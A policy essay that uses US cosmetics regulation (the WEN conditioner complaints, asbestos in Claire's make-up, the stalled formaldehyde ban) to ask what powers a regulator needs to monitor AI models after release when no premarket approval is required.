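# US Cosmetics Regulation as a Precedent for Monitoring AI Models After Release

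## How cosmetics are sold in the United States without prior approval

Companies in the United States can sell a new shampoo or lipstick without premarket approval, which is permission a maker must get from a regulator before selling or releasing a product. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that oversees food, medicines and cosmetics, does not review the finished product beforehand. It relies instead on post-market surveillance, which means collecting evidence of harm once a product is in use and stepping in if the product proves harmful or its label untrue.

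Cosmetics have been sold in the United States without prior approval since 1938, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models now release their products on similar terms. Developers don't need a federal license to release a model, so much depends on what people notice afterwards and who has the power to respond. Cosmetics provide more than eighty years of experience with this arrangement. For most of that time the FDA had few tools for surveillance, until Congress added several in 2022.

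### Lash Lure and the 1938 Act

When Congress passed the first general food and drug law in 1906, it left cosmetics out. Lash Lure, an eyelash and eyebrow dye that beauty salons applied in the early 1930s, showed the harm this omission could allow. It contained paraphenylenediamine (PPD), a chemical derived from coal tar that causes allergic reactions in some people. The American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Lash Lure and Paraphenylenediamine* describes six cases published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1933 and 1934. The first patient's eyelids became severely inflamed, and the patient got full relief only after every lash was removed. A healthy 52-year-old woman died eight days after a salon plucked one of her eyebrows and applied the dye, presumably from a bacterial infection that entered through the plucked skin. The manufacturer had enclosed a form in each package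 for customers to sign, releasing the salon, the distributor and itself from blame for any injury.

The FDA had no authority to act against the product, as FDA's *Eyelash Dyes* (1995) acknowledges, so its staff turned to publicity. They took an exhibit, which a reporter named the "Chamber of Horrors", to the 1933 World's Fair in Chicago, according to FDA's *Public Outreach Remains Powerful Agency Tool*. One panel showed a woman with badly damaged eyes. Another showed a woman left almost bald by Koremlu, a hair-removal cream containing thallium acetate, which was then a common ingredient in rat poison.

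The law took five more years to pass, and cosmetics were only part of the reason it did. Meadows (2006) writes in *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* that a bill introduced in 1933 stalled until 107 people had died from a poisonous medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Cosmetics and Personal Care Products* (2022) cites the industry's worry about states enacting their own laws as another pressure. Lash Lure probably explains why the bill covered cosmetics better than it explains why the bill passed. President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on June 25, 1938, and Lash Lure was the first product the FDA seized under it.

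### Cosmetics, adulteration and misbranding

The 1938 Act defines a cosmetic by its intended use, as an article that people rub, pour, sprinkle, spray or otherwise apply to the body "for cleansing, beautifying, promoting attractiveness, or altering the appearance". The definition excludes soap. A product counts as a drug if its purpose is to prevent or treat an illness, or to alter the body's structure or the way it works, even if it also changes how someone looks. A deodorant is therefore a cosmetic and an antiperspirant is a drug. The seller's claims can determine how a product is classified. For example, the word "sunscreen" on a lipstick has generally been enough to make it a drug as well as a cosmetic. Companies have good reason to keep their products classified only as cosmetics, since this saves them considerable time and expense.

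Within that category, the Act prohibits interstate trade in products that are adulterated or misbranded. Adulteration concerns the product's composition and condition. Under the text in the U.S. Code (2014), the compilation of federal statutes, a cosmetic is adulterated in any of these cases:

- it contains a poisonous or harmful substance that may injure people who use it as the label directs, or in the customary way;
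- it consists of filthy, putrid or decomposed matter, even in part;
- insanitary conditions during preparation, packing or storage may have contaminated it or made it harmful;
- its container may make the contents harmful;
- it contains an unsafe color additive.

The first and last of these have an exception for certain hair dyes. A cosmetic is misbranded if its labeling is false or misleading, if required information is missing or hard to read, or if its container is misleading. The FDA also treats omitting material facts, such as a warning needed for safe use, as misbranding.

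These are standards for judging a product, and they do not explain how to make a safe one. To enforce them, someone has to gather evidence that a particular product does not meet them.

### Who had to prove what

From 1938 to 2022, a company was legally responsible for the safety of its cosmetics but did not have to prove that safety to the FDA. Its evidence, known as safety substantiation, could consist of existing toxicology data on the ingredients and on similar products, plus any further tests that seemed appropriate. The FDA prescribed no particular tests. By regulation, a product without adequate substantiation had to carry the warning "The safety of this product has not been determined." This rule was close to unenforceable because the FDA could not make companies test their products or hand over their findings, as an official of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's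 audit agency, told a House subcommittee in 1978.

The burden therefore fell on the FDA, as Foley says when comparing US and European rules in *The Cosmetic Industry*. The agency first needed reliable information that a product was adulterated or misbranded. It could then ask a federal court, through the Department of Justice, to block further shipments or have the goods seized. It could also seek criminal charges. Without going to court, it could inspect factories, send warning letters and turn away imports at the border.

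The FDA could make enforcement easier by writing a rule against an ingredient. After it banned methylene chloride from cosmetics in 1989 because of a possible cancer risk, it only had to show that a product contained the chemical, not that the product was dangerous. But the agency rarely used this power. As of 2022, the Congressional Research Service's list of ingredient rules included restrictions on about ten substances or groups of substances, such as mercury compounds and chloroform.

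The FDA applied the burden of proof in a doubtful case in 1996, when it denied a petition to treat urocanic acid, another cosmetic ingredient, as harmful. It reviewed the science and found that the evidence did not establish harm, so the ingredient could stay in use. That may well have been the right decision on the facts, but the same reasoning would apply to an ingredient that nobody had studied properly.

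Uncertainty about a new drug, by contrast, can keep it off the market. The same 1938 Act required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before they marketed it. The check was weak at first because an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA intervened. Congress tightened it in 1962, after news reports about thalidomide, a sleeping pill associated with the birth of thousands of malformed babies in Western Europe. Since then, manufacturers have had to supply substantial evidence that a new drug works, and the FDA has had to approve it explicitly. Many over-the-counter medicines, however, can go on sale without individual approval if they follow a monograph, a published set of conditions on ingredients, doses and labels.

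### Color additives, the main exception

Congress did require approval for one class of cosmetic ingredient. Under the 1938 Act, companies had to use coal-tar colors from government-certified batches, and amendments in 1960 extended premarket approval to color additives generally. A company that wants to use a new color must petition the FDA and include full reports of its safety investigations. The FDA looks for convincing evidence that, with reasonable certainty, the intended use will cause no harm. It decides whether to list the color in a regulation and on what conditions, which can be narrow. FD&C Red No. 4, for instance, is allowed only in externally applied cosmetics, which the FDA defines to exclude products for the lips. For some colors, mostly those derived from petroleum, FDA chemists also analyze a sample of each new batch.

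Coal-tar hair dyes do not need this approval. They are also exempt from the ban on harmful substances if the label warns of skin irritation, tells users to do a preliminary test and cautions that dyeing the eyelashes or eyebrows may cause blindness. The exemption does not cover eyelash and eyebrow dyes, so PPD, the chemical in Lash Lure, became illegal for use on the lashes. It remains legal and widely used in hair dye, although about 1.5 percent of people are allergic to it, according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology. Congress has kept the exemption even though a congressional committee report recommended ending it in 1952 and GAO made the same recommendation in the late 1970s.

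The FDA has not always enforced approval requirements, even where the law imposes them. Tattoo inks count as cosmetics and their pigments as color additives, so the pigments would normally need review. Wells (2023), in *FDA Regulation of Cosmetics and Personal Care Products*, reports that the agency traditionally chose not to enforce this requirement, citing other public health priorities and a lack of evidence of safety problems. Reports of infections and other reactions later led the agency to examine the inks more closely.

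### What the FDA could not require

Before the 2022 reform, the FDA had weaker powers over cosmetics than over drugs even after sale, so little made up for the lack of premarket approval. Drug companies had to go through an approval process and meet extensive duties afterwards, while cosmetics companies were free of most of these requirements. The table shows the position just before the reform, drawing on the Congressional Research Service's account.

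| Requirement or power | Cosmetics | Drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | Color additives only, with the hair-dye exemption | New drugs; many over-the-counter drugs follow a monograph instead |
| Registration of factories | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| Listing of products | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| Reports of adverse events by companies | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| Manufacturing standards | Guidelines | Binding rules |
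| Recall by government order | None | Some kinds, such as controlled substances |

An adverse event is a harmful health-related event associated with using a product, whether or not the product caused it. The FDA could not require cosmetics companies to report adverse events or pass on customer complaints. It kept a database of reports that consumers, doctors and companies submitted voluntarily. Such passive reporting works only when someone notices a harm, connects it to a product and tells the agency. The reports helped the FDA direct its enforcement, as when it issued an import alert for henna intended for use on the skin, a use it had never approved.

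Instead of requiring registration, the FDA had run the Voluntary Cosmetic Registration Program since 1974. Companies could register their factories and file a statement of each product's ingredients for free. The industry's own safety panel, the Cosmetic Ingredient Review, used the filings to help decide which ingredients to examine first, though companies were free to ignore its findings. The FDA estimated that only about a third of manufacturers filed ingredient statements. Linda Katz, then head of the agency's cosmetics office, said in 2017 that the agency did not know how many tattoo ink manufacturers there were, where they were or what they made. Such gaps make it harder to respond to a contaminated batch and to plan routine inspections, because the FDA uses registration to decide where to inspect.

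Recalls were voluntary as well. The FDA could ask a company to recall a dangerous cosmetic, classify the hazard and check whether the recall had worked, but it could not order a recall, although it could for food, medical devices and tobacco products. If a cosmetics company refused, the agency could only warn the public or go to court with whatever evidence it had.

These gaps made one another worse. Without injury reports, the FDA might not learn of a problem, and even if it did, it would struggle to prove the problem without access to safety files. Congress closed most of these gaps in the Modernization of Cosmetics Regulation Act of 2022 (the 2022 Act), but cosmetics still don't need premarket approval.

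### Releasing an AI model

An AI model is a computer program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training the model on data. Releasing a model means making it available to people outside the company, and there are two main ways to do this. A hosted model stays on servers that the developer controls, and customers send it requests through an app or a programming interface. The developer can record how people use the model, and can change it or switch it off for everyone. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for download. People can then run copies on their own machines, modify them and pass them on, and the developer cannot directly see that use or recall the copies.

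A jar of face cream falls between an open-weight AI model and a hosted one in how much control its maker keeps after release. The maker loses track of the jar once it is sold, as a developer does with open weights, but shops can pull unsold stock and the jar eventually runs out. A hosted model stays under its developer's control. Much of the evidence about its use is already in that company's records, so an outside regulator's difficulty is likely to be getting access to them.

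As of early December 2026, no US federal law requires a developer to get a license before releasing either kind. An executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026 encourages developers to give the government early access to their most advanced models but does not require it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* puts the access period at up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have since agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by December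 31. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that these pledges are also voluntary. Practice may be stricter than the law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a pending Senate bill to require approval before release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach.

AI developers and cosmetics companies can therefore both release products to the public before any regulator has ruled on whether those products are safe. If a regulator does not approve products before release, what information and powers does it need?

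## WEN conditioner: complaints that did not reach the regulator

In July 2016 the FDA announced that it was investigating WEN by Chaz Dean, a hair conditioner, after receiving 127 reports of hair loss, rashes and similar problems. The companies behind the conditioner had received more than 21,000 complaints, which the law did not require them to share with the FDA. Senators who wanted to make companies report serious harms cited the case, and Congress imposed that duty in the 2022 Act.

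### From 127 reports to 21,000 complaints

Chaz Dean, a Los Angeles hairstylist, created WEN, and Guthy-Renker marketed it, partly through late-night infomercials. Its cleansing conditioner cleans hair without lather or traditional detergents. Customers had blamed WEN for hair loss since at least 2010, according to Snopes' *FDA Investigates Complaints About WEN Hair Care Products* (2016). The FDA first learned of such problems with cleansing conditioners in 2011, according to its *Hair Cleansing Products*.

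One user was Eliana Lawrence, a nine-year-old in Denver. Her mother told the New York Times that she used WEN on Eliana's hair about three times in late 2014, and that Eliana was bald within three weeks. Most of her hair later grew back. The article appears in *Exploring Current Practices in Cosmetic Development and Safety* (2018), the record of a September 2016 hearing before the Senate's health committee (HELP).

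The FDA received its 127 reports between February 2011 and July 7, 2016, or about two a month. That was a lot for one brand, because the agency typically received 300 to 400 adverse event reports a year for all cosmetics. The FDA learned of the 21,000 complaints while inspecting the sites where the companies made and distributed WEN. It had no legal right to see complaint records, so it presumably found out only because the companies cooperated.

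People who react badly to a shampoo may well call the number on the bottle rather than a government agency. Senator Susan Collins told the hearing that she had called the number on a personal care product after reacting to it. The person who answered asked whether she had gone to an emergency room or seen a doctor. She had done neither, so the company mailed her coupons.

The FDA told the Senate HELP Committee in October 2016 that the lack of a reporting duty had "significantly delayed" its response, which is probably true but explains only part of the delay. The agency had known about hair-loss reports for five years before it warned the public on July 19, 2016. Over about that period, it conducted 13 investigations because of adverse event reports, seven of them about WEN. HBW Insight's *Sen. Alexander Questions FDA's Slow Response To WEN Complaints* reports that the committee's chairman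 wanted the agency to explain the timing of its alert. The FDA had about $14 million for all its cosmetics work in 2016 and inspected roughly a hundred firms a year. More reports would have made the problem harder to overlook, but the agency would still have needed staff to follow them up.

### Why 0.6 percent is not a reporting rate

The 127 reports to the FDA equal about 0.6 percent of the 21,000 complaints to the companies, but this is not a reliable estimate of the share of injuries that reached the FDA. The people who wrote to the FDA may not be among those who complained to the companies. Some customers may have complained more than once, or to both Guthy-Renker and Chaz Dean's own company. The complaints also ranged from irritation to baldness, and people with severe reactions may be more likely to contact the government. Neither count includes people who told nobody, so the true share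 could have been even lower than 0.6 percent.

A public relations representative for Chaz Dean disputed the larger figure in a National Public Radio story republished by the Boston broadcaster GBH, saying the company had not received that many complaints. That figure, from the FDA, combined complaints to both companies, so both statements could be true. Even if three-quarters of the complaints were duplicates or trivial, the companies would still have received about 40 times as many as the FDA, so double counting is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

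To judge how risky WEN was, the FDA would also have needed to know how many people had used it. Public figures vary widely. The Rose Sheet's *WEN Consumers To Begin Filing Claims Under Approved Class Settlement* says that a lawsuit over the product covered up to 6 million people, while TotalBeauty quotes a company statement that mentions "hundreds of thousands of customers". The 21,000 complaints would be 0.35 percent of 6 million users, but 7 percent of 300,000. Guthy-Renker presumably had sales records that could have narrowed this range, much as the developer of a hosted AI model has records of its use.

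Complaint counts are also hard to compare across varieties of WEN. Sweet Almond Mint drew 5,689 complaints and Lavender 2,537, according to an FDA notice that Snopes quotes. Sweet Almond Mint may have been more harmful, or more people may have bought it. Even a reliable count of users would not have shown whether WEN caused the hair loss, because some users would have lost hair anyway from illness, medication, hormonal changes or stress. The FDA would also have needed to know how common hair loss was among similar people who did not use WEN.

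### How publicity changed the count

By November 15, 2016, the FDA had received 1,386 reports about WEN directly from consumers (FDA, 2017). The total had grown by 1,259 in a little over four months, or nearly 300 a month. In its July alert, the agency had asked consumers and doctors to report cases. The Rose Sheet's *Consumers, Health Practitioners Heeded FDA’s Call For WEN-Related AEs* credits this appeal with about 1,000 reports in just over two months. Newspapers were also covering the story.

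Many of the new reports probably described older injuries that people had not thought to report or had not connected with the conditioner, since there is no sign that WEN became about 150 times more harmful that summer. Others may have come from people whose hair loss had a different cause. Bruce Brod, a dermatologist at the University of Pennsylvania, warned in the GBH story about a "suggestive herd effect", in which one person's complaint of an itchy scalp leads another to make the same complaint. Publicity can therefore prompt both real and mistaken reports, and the total doesn't show how many there are of each.

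Lawsuits can also increase the number of reports. The FDA told the Senate HELP Committee that it received 531 reports about cosmetics in 2015, but this total excluded about 1,500 related to a class action over talc. Including them would have nearly quadrupled that year's total.

### Thirteen years of cosmetic reports

The FDA opened its database of adverse event reports to the public in 2016. *Adverse Events Reported to the US Food and Drug Administration for Cosmetics* (Kwa, Welty and Xu, 2017), a research letter in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, counts 5,144 events in the cosmetics reports that consumers and health professionals submitted from 2004 to 2016, an average of 396 a year. The companies that sold WEN had received about four times as many complaints as the FDA had received reports about all cosmetics in 13 years.

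Hair care products accounted for 1,805 of the events, skin care for 1,148 and tattoos for 388. On average, 35 percent of reports described a serious outcome, which the researchers defined as serious injury, disability, a birth defect or death. The share was 44 percent for hair care and 52 percent for baby products. These percentages are based on reports from people who chose to submit them, so they are weak evidence of how often the products injure their users.

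The yearly total of reports rose from 706 in 2015 to 1,591 in 2016, an increase of 125 percent. The research letter also gives an increase of 300 percent, measured against the 13-year average. Subtracting the 1,259 reports about WEN that the FDA received between July and November leaves about 330 for 2016, which is below that average. This estimate is rough because the FDA's published counts do not exactly match those in the study, but it suggests that the 2016 jump came mostly from the FDA's appeal for reports about one brand and is poor evidence that cosmetics in general were becoming more dangerous.

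Kwa and colleagues based their main conclusion on the low number of reports. Xu said in Northwestern University's *Cosmetic complaints climb but products still on market* that a few hundred reports a year, for an industry with millions of products, pointed to significant under-reporting. The researchers called for broader reporting, especially by manufacturers, and for closer coordination with other sources such as poison-center data. They argued that without good data, the FDA could only react to consumer pressure. They supported a Senate bill that would make companies report adverse events and let the FDA order recalls. They also suggested considering a form of premarket approval for products that fall between cosmetics and drugs.

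They also acknowledged the limits of the database. Nobody had determined whether the products caused the reported harms, and the only personal details were age and sex. Crowell & Moring's *Recent Happenings in Advertising & Product Risk Management* (2017), a law firm's newsletter for companies, cited these limits and said the study read like an "advocacy piece". This is a fair objection to treating the 5,144 reports as proven injuries. It is a weaker objection to the call for more reporting, because missing medical details are a good reason to want better reports.

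Researchers can look for warning signs in such a database without knowing how many people use each product. Sun, Xiang and Fan (2026), in *Facial Skincare Adverse Event Atlas and Safety Signals From openFDA Cosmetic Reports*, do this for facial skincare using a measure called the reporting odds ratio:

reporting odds ratio = (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d)

Here *a* is the number of reports about a product that mention a particular reaction, and *b* is the number that do not. The same counts for the comparison products are *c* and *d*. For example, if 60 of 100 reports about a conditioner mention hair loss, compared with 100 of 1,000 reports about other products, the ratio is (60 ÷ 40) ÷ (100 ÷ 900), or 13.5.

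A result like this would be a good reason to investigate the conditioner. It would not mean that users were 13.5 times as likely to lose their hair, because the calculation does not include the number of users. A news story linking the conditioner to hair loss would also raise the ratio by prompting more reports of hair loss.

### Looking for a cause

If the companies had passed on every complaint as it arrived, the FDA would have known much sooner that WEN might be causing harm, but it still would not have known whether WEN was responsible. The agency told the Senate HELP Committee that consumers' reports typically lacked information it needed to assess the problem medically. To trace a case of hair loss to one product, an investigator would want to know about the person's health, medicines and other hair products. The other hair products mattered here because, as Crowell & Moring note,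 the companies sold WEN as part of a kit.

The companies denied that WEN was to blame. A Guthy-Renker spokesman told the New York Times that the company believed its "evidence and studies" showed WEN was safe and did not cause hair loss. The FDA asked for the companies' safety data. The Environmental Working Group, which campaigned for stricter cosmetics rules, said Guthy-Renker had commissioned at least 13 safety studies and withheld nine of them from the agency (EWG, 2016).

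By August 2016 the FDA had found no evidence of contamination or misbranding, so it had no case to take to court. HBW Insight's *FDA Tests WEN Conditioner’s MI/MCI Content In Pursuit Of Hair-Loss Answers* reports that the agency also measured the product's levels of two preservatives, methylisothiazolinone and methylchloroisothiazolinone. An allergic reaction on the scalp was one possible cause of the hair loss.

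The FDA later paid Columbia University's dermatology department to investigate further. The final report, *Studies on Hair Loss (Alopecia) Associated with Use of Cosmetic Hair Products* (2022), came 11 years after the agency first learned of the problem. The researchers treated mice over a prolonged period with either WEN's Sweet Almond Mint conditioner or a cleanser from another brand, DevaCurl, and both groups developed abnormal hair growth cycles. The researchers also assessed five ingredients the products shared, including the two preservatives. The FDA concludes in its summary that the study could not firmly connect the products or their ingredients with hair loss. The results make it more plausible that WEN harmed some users, but they cannot show how many of the 21,000 complaints were justified.

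The lawsuit over WEN did not resolve the question either. Customers had brought a class action in a federal court in California, and Guthy-Renker agreed to settle for $26.25 million in late June 2016, a few weeks before the FDA's alert. Claimants could receive a flat payment of up to $25, or up to $20,000 if they could document an injury. The agreement also provided for a warning on the label.

The US District Court for the Central District of California made the settlement final on August 21, 2017, in its *Order Granting Final Approval and Entering Final Judgment*. The settlement covered people in the United States who had bought or used WEN between November 2007 and September 2016, and $5.5 million went to the customers' lawyers. Under the order, the agreement was not an admission of liability, and any money left over would pay for research on hair and scalp problems. WEN's makers called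 the settlement a business decision and said the product was safe. They kept selling it while the FDA investigated.

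## Asbestos in Claire's make-up: a refused recall and a slow harm

Unlike people who lost hair after using WEN, children who wore contaminated eye shadow from Claire's, a chain of shops selling make-up and accessories to girls, had no sign that anything was wrong. On March 5, 2019, the FDA announced that laboratory tests had found asbestos, a group of fibrous minerals that can cause cancer when inhaled, in three of the chain's products. Claire's refused the FDA's request to recall them, and the FDA had no power to order a recall.

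The power to order a recall lets the FDA overcome a refusal like Claire's, but the FDA can't use it until somebody finds the asbestos, which is invisible in the make-up. Formaldehyde in hair straighteners is a different problem, because the FDA has known about that hazard for years and has not finished a rule against it.

### Who tested the make-up

Many face powders and eye shadows contain talc, a soft mineral that absorbs moisture and stops powder from caking. Asbestos can form close to talc in the ground, so talc from a badly chosen mine may be contaminated. People have raised this concern about cosmetics since the 1970s, according to FDA's *Talc*.

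The first evidence against Claire's came from television stations, which commissioned laboratory tests of children's make-up in 2017 and reported asbestos in products from Claire's and another chain, Justice. Justice recalled eight products that September, and Claire's took eight make-up sets out of its stores in December. These dates come from a joint statement by Scott Gottlieb, then the FDA's commissioner, and Susan Mayne, who ran its food and cosmetics center. The trade magazine Happi reprinted the statement in full. Because private laboratories had done the tests, the FDA wanted to confirm the results itself.

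On March 23, 2018, the FDA asked for help from a Utah laboratory run by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. The laboratory examined seven cosmetics and two samples of talc. *Report of Evaluation of Cosmetics and Cosmetic Talc for FDA* (Crane, 2019) describes fibers of tremolite, a mineral that sometimes takes the form of asbestos, in three of the five Claire's products and in a Justice shimmer powder, and calls them "likely asbestos".

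The FDA also hired a private laboratory, AMA Analytical Services, which tested samples without knowing what they were. Its *Certificate of Analysis* (2019) records tremolite in two Claire's products, a compact powder and a contour palette. Both laboratories reported in late February 2019, about eleven months after the FDA's request to OSHA.

Claire's had meanwhile faced similar findings abroad. The Dutch health and safety regulator ordered it to remove several products from shops, according to a Reuters story in the Lincoln Daily News. In March 2018 the company questioned the accuracy of the Dutch tests and said that independent laboratories in Europe and the United States had found its products "compliant with all relevant cosmetic safety regulations".

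### What counts as asbestos

Claire's disputed the FDA's results too, according to ABC News' *Claire's issues voluntary recall of 3 makeup products* (2019). Objections to asbestos tests on talc can be worth taking seriously, because careful laboratories can reach different answers about the same powder.

One reason is that tremolite counts as asbestos only when it has grown as fibers. It can also occur as blocks, which grinding can break into splinters that look like short fibers. Under the rules Crane applies, a particle counts as a fiber if it is at least 5 micrometers (thousandths of a millimeter) long and at least three times as long as it is wide. A splinter could meet the three-to-one test without having grown as asbestos, whose fibers are often more than 20 times as long as they are wide.

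Some of the tremolite particles AMA found in the compact powder were small blocks, while others were more than 100 times as long as they were wide. The amount of tremolite also varied. AMA tested three portions of the powder and calculated that tremolite made up between 1.35 and 1.82 percent of one, but between 9.86 and 15.5 percent of another, where a single large particle accounted for 85 percent of the tremolite. It would have been wrong to quote the higher figure as the amount of asbestos in the product.

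The case against the contour palette is stronger. OSHA's laboratory photographed a tremolite fiber in it that was 109 micrometers long and 0.4 micrometers wide. A fiber more than 270 times as long as it is wide is hard to explain as a splinter. AMA also found small amounts of chrysotile in all three portions it tested. OSHA's definition counts all chrysotile as asbestos, so an argument about the shape of tremolite would not affect this finding.

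Test results also depend on the instrument. X-ray diffraction identifies a mineral from the way its crystals scatter X-rays, but in practice it misses minerals that make up less than about 1 percent of a sample. It detected no asbestos in any of the products OSHA's laboratory examined, including those in which microscopes showed tremolite fibers. According to Happi's report on the FDA's later review of test methods, the cosmetics industry adopted a voluntary method in 1976 that starts with X-ray diffraction and uses a light microscope only if the X-rays detect a suspect mineral. A company could follow that method honestly and get a clean result for contaminated powder. If the laboratories that cleared Claire's products used this method, both they and the FDA could have accurately reported what their instruments showed.

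Light microscopes can miss asbestos, and they can also raise false alarms. Between 2018 and 2019, AMA tested 52 talc-containing cosmetics for the FDA and found asbestos in nine using a transmission electron microscope, which magnifies far more. Light microscopy had detected none in seven of those nine, according to the FDA's results table. In another Claire's palette, OSHA's laboratory saw possible asbestos under a light microscope, but the electron microscope showed fibers of a titanium compound.

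On this evidence, the FDA was right to warn the public. Its tests did not show how much asbestos a child would have inhaled or how likely that child was to become ill, which would require measuring the dust people breathe while putting on make-up. But the product had no medical benefit and was sold to children, so the lack of those measurements would have been a poor reason to leave it in use.

### A refusal that lasted a week

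When the company refused to recall the three products, the FDA responded on March 5 by publicly warning consumers not to use them and disclosing the refusal. The agency could have gone to court instead, but it would have had to defend the disputed tests before a judge.

A Claire's spokeswoman said the chain had taken the three products out of its stores "out of an abundance of caution" and was removing its other talc-based cosmetics too, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FDA confirms asbestos found in Claire's makeup products* (2019). Claire's could do this and still refuse a recall, because clearing the shelves protects future customers, while a recall also tells people who already own the product to stop using it. Claire's had sold the three products since October 2016, so many were probably already in customers' homes.

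A week later, on March 12, Claire's announced a voluntary recall, and CBS News reported that the company now told buyers to stop using the make-up. The company's notice, issued through the FDA's website, referred to the "possible presence" of asbestos, so Claire's had not fully accepted the findings. In late May it recalled another product, a make-up set named after the entertainer JoJo Siwa, after AMA found asbestos in it too. The FDA updated its warning on June 6 (FDA, 2019).

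Publicity worked within a week, which is a fair point in favor of voluntary recalls. But Claire's was a national chain that depended on parents' trust and had emerged from bankruptcy only five months earlier. An obscure online seller might have ignored the warning, and fewer customers would have heard it. In their statement, Gottlieb and Mayne listed mandatory recalls among the tools that a more modern law could provide. Congress added that power in 2022, and in October 2026 the FDA finalized its guidance on using it, as Ritter (2026) reported in *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Mandatory Cosmetic Recalls*.

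A recall order would have shortened the delay by several days at most. The three products had been in shops for more than a year before the FDA began testing them, and they stayed on sale during the eleven months of testing. Most of the avoidable exposure therefore came before the FDA had grounds to order a recall.

It is also unclear which make-up the recall should have covered. The FDA's warning named lot 07/15 of the compact powder, but its later table of AMA's results lists the contaminated lot as 06/16. This could be a clerical error, or the two laboratories could have tested different lots that both contained asbestos. Customers would have needed to know which explanation was right to tell from the lot number whether their compact was affected.

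### Why users could not report it

Asbestos fibers are too small to see and have no smell or taste. Breathing them in causes no immediate symptoms, according to the City of St. Louis' *Health Alert* (2019), issued after the recall. The cancers that asbestos causes usually appear decades later. A girl who used the contour palette at nine might become ill in her forties or fifties, long after she has thrown it out and forgotten the brand. She might also have been exposed to asbestos in an old school building or on a parent's work clothes, and a doctor could not tell from the disease which source caused it.

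Passive reporting therefore could not have revealed the asbestos. A duty on companies to forward complaints would have helped with WEN, but not with Claire's make-up, because customers had nothing to complain about. The reporting odds ratio would not have helped either, because it compares reports that people have already made. Claire's spokeswoman said in March 2019 that there was "no evidence" that any of its products were unsafe. If she meant that no customers had fallen ill, the same would have been true of a heavily contaminated product.

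Laboratory testing avoids this problem because it examines the product itself, so nobody has to be injured first. The FDA could buy make-up in a shop and test it without the maker's permission. But somebody still has to decide what to test and what to look for, and a sample can easily miss a contaminated batch. The FDA's survey in 2009 and 2010 found no asbestos in the 34 cosmetics it covered. Only four of the nine talc suppliers the agency approached sent samples, and the agency acknowledged that the results did not prove that most products were clean. In the later tests, AMA found asbestos in one lot of Johnson's Baby Powder and none in another.

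The nine positive results out of 52 also do not show how much make-up is contaminated. FDA (2020) cautions against this reading because the agency deliberately included children's products and items that others had already reported as contaminated. The agency could not easily have drawn a representative sample, because companies did not have to list their products. In 2019, Gottlieb and Mayne were still asking the industry how many cosmetics contained talc.

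Some defects in AI models are probably hidden from users in a similar way. If a model that screens job applications slightly marks down one group of applicants, a rejected applicant sees only the rejection. A tester can measure the gap in scores by submitting thousands of applications that differ only in the applicant's group. Harm reports are a poor substitute for testing a model for such defects, even if every user files them conscientiously.

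### Formaldehyde in hair straighteners

Some hair-straightening treatments contain formaldehyde or chemicals that release it when a stylist heats the hair. Formaldehyde can cause allergic sensitization and breathing problems, and researchers have linked it to some cancers, including myeloid leukemia, according to Cancer Health's *FDA misses fifth deadline to ban cancer-causing formaldehyde in hair straighteners*. Complaints would reveal only part of this harm, because users and salon workers can notice stinging eyes or a cough during a treatment but not a raised risk of cancer.

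Researchers can look for the rest by asking large numbers of women which products they use and comparing how many in each group develop cancer. Unlike a file of complaints, this method includes women who never suspect a product and women who stay well. A 2022 paper from the Sister Study, a long-running study of American women, linked straighteners to uterine cancer. The risk was higher among women who had used them more than four times in the previous year.

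That is a reason for concern, but it does not show that formaldehyde caused the cancers. Straighteners vary in their ingredients, and women who use them often may differ from other women in ways that also affect their risk. The review *Association between hair dye use and human cancers* describes a group in which women who dyed their hair had more of certain ovarian tumors, but frequent use of straighteners was also reported in the group, so it is hard to tell which product mattered. The review also found several studies that linked straightening at least four times a year to ovarian cancer.

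There is a case for restricting formaldehyde even without these studies, because the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, already classifies it as a carcinogen. Members of Congress pointed this out in a letter to the FDA's commissioner, published by the Office of Rep. Velázquez. By 2024, the FDA had been in conflict with makers of formaldehyde-releasing hair straighteners for at least a decade, according to Citeline's *Formaldehyde Hair-Smoothing Ban Still ‘High Priority’ For US FDA*.

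The agency could have used its long-standing power to restrict an ingredient by rule, as it did with methylene chloride in 1989. In October 2023 it said it planned to propose a ban on formaldehyde and formaldehyde-releasing chemicals in hair-smoothing and hair-straightening products. Its target was April 2024, which it moved to July and then to September (NPR, *The FDA misses its deadline again to propose a ban on formaldehyde*, 2024). In January 2025 President Trump's order pausing new regulations delayed the plan again (Edwards, *FDA Formaldehyde Ban in Hair Products on Hold Once Again*, 2025).

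The FDA then missed a target of December 2025, the fifth by Cancer Health's count. A spokesperson told CNN that the rule remained "a priority for the Agency" (Howard, *FDA misses another deadline on proposed ban on formaldehyde in hair-straightening products*). The federal regulatory agenda of July 3, 2026 still placed the ban at the proposal stage, with publication planned for 2026, according to ChemRadar's *US FDA 2026 Regulatory Plan* (2026). Publication would only open a public comment period. The ban would take effect after the FDA had considered the comments and issued a final rule.

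Some states have moved faster than the FDA. EWG's *FDA deadline to ban formaldehyde in hair straighteners looms* (2025) notes that California has banned formaldehyde in personal care products since January 2025. In states without a ban, salon customers may depend on the manufacturer or stylist to choose a safer product. More injury reports or a recall power would not necessarily change this, because the FDA has had enough information to plan a ban since 2023 but has not decided to issue it.

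### The talc-testing rule

Congress tried to prevent a similar delay over asbestos. The 2022 Act required the FDA to write rules that set standard methods for detecting asbestos in cosmetics containing talc and make companies use them. The agency had a head start, because it had formed a working group on the subject with other federal agencies in 2018 and published the group's scientific opinions in January 2022.

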